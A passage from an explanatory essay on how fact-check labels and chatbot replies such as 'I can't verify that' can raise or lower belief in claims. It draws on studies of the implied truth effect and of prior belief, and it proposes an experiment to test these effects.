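The tag hardly affected Biden voters, since nearly all of them already rejected the claims. The results support neither expectation in general. The tag may have lowered belief among people who voted for neither candidate and raised it among some Trump voters. The study included only 290 Trump voters, and Blanchar and Norris are more confident that the tag failed to persuade them than that it backfired. It may have failed because Trump voters would expect their opponents to dispute the claims, true or not.

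Blanchar and Norris also cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which the label "disputed" slightly lowered the perceived accuracy of fake headlines, but less than "rated false" did. This fits the finding by Park and colleagues that divided opinion among fact-checkers has little effect.

The best evidence that people can take a claim to have passed a check comes from claims with no label. In the *implied truth effect*, putting warnings on some false stories makes the other stories seem more credible. *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* (Dizikes, 2020) describes two experiments by Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand with 6,739 Americans. Without labels, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false stories. When some of the false stories carried a "FALSE" label, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the labeled stories and 36.2% of the unlabeled false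 ones.

Rand calls this inference "perfectly rational", because a story without a label may have passed a check. When the researchers also labelled some true stories "TRUE", the share for unlabelled false stories fell to 26.9%. Readers could then take a missing label to mean only that nobody had checked the story.

A similar contrast might make a claim more believable when a chatbot says "I can't verify that". If the chatbot calls most rumours false, a user may take anything milder as a partial endorsement. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people who saw all of ChatGPT's replies read 22 that called a headline false and only three that called one true, so contrast could have contributed to the rise in belief. But contrast should also have raised belief in the 13 true headlines, and that didn't happen. The comparison with missing labels is also imperfect, because a chatbot that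 says "I can't verify that" tells the user outright that it has not confirmed the claim, which a missing label leaves unstated.

Human fact-checking is lopsided in the same way. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), verdicts of "True" or "Mostly True" make up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes'. Readers used to such sites may therefore not expect clear confirmation when a claim is true.

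### Why the same words can raise or lower belief

Prior belief could affect whether someone's belief in a claim rises or falls, as well as how much it changes. Someone who thinks a story is absurd expects the chatbot to call it false, so "I can't verify that" may surprise them and make the story seem more plausible. The same answer may make someone less sure of a story they thought was obviously true, because they expected the chatbot to confirm it. This would explain why belief in two outlandish headlines rose in the ChatGPT experiment, but it is a conjecture, because the analysis didn't compare people who had found those headlines absurd with people who had not.

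Researchers have tested the role of prior belief mainly with other labels. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a "Mostly False" label moved people who had believed a rumour by 0.82 points, compared with similar people who saw no label. A "Mostly True" label moved people who had disbelieved a rumour by only 0.59 points. If that difference holds for chatbots, wrongly convincing someone that a true story is false may be harder to undo than wrongly convincing them that a false story is true. Ratings also became less extreme the second time even without a label, so some of the change that He and colleagues measured could have happened without a chatbot.

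How thorough the check seems should also matter. Consider three replies to the question about the senator:

- "I can't verify that."
- "I haven't searched, and my training data end before Tuesday."
- "I searched today's news and her office's website and found nothing. Her office announced her last two hospital stays within hours."

The reply that mentions the cutoff isn't evidence either way, but the one that describes a search is evidence that the stay didn't happen. A user who gets the bare reply has to guess which situation applies. If they imagine a thorough search, they will take the reply to mean "probably not", even if the chatbot never looked.

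That is how a careful reader should respond to these replies. We don't know whether ordinary readers do, because no published experiment appears to have varied only the thoroughness of an AI's check. Readers can, however, respond to the reason a fact-checker gives for being undecided, as the difference between "Lack of Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" shows.

A reply could also say what would settle the matter, such as a statement from the senator's office due that afternoon. This might encourage the user to wait instead of treating the search as final. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study in which people themselves checked claims in articles based on data, found that participants were less confident when they judged a claim unverifiable (4.8 out of 7) than when they judged it verified (6.6). They might therefore be willing to revise a verdict of "unverifiable", though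 the study didn't test this.

Explanations can also discourage people from checking the evidence themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared AI fact checks that explained the system's uncertainty, explained its verdict, or explained nothing. People were more likely to open all the evidence documents when the system gave no explanation (83%) than when it explained its uncertainty (55%) or its verdict (57%). A detailed "I can't verify that" might have the same effect, which would be a problem if the chatbot had missed something in the sources. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and showing readers the retrieved passages was safer.

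A direct test would show people the three replies about the senator, or similar ones, for many true and false claims. Including true claims would let the researchers distinguish a useful warning from a reply that makes people doubt everything. Another group would rate each claim twice without seeing any reply, so that the researchers could subtract the change that comes from being asked again.
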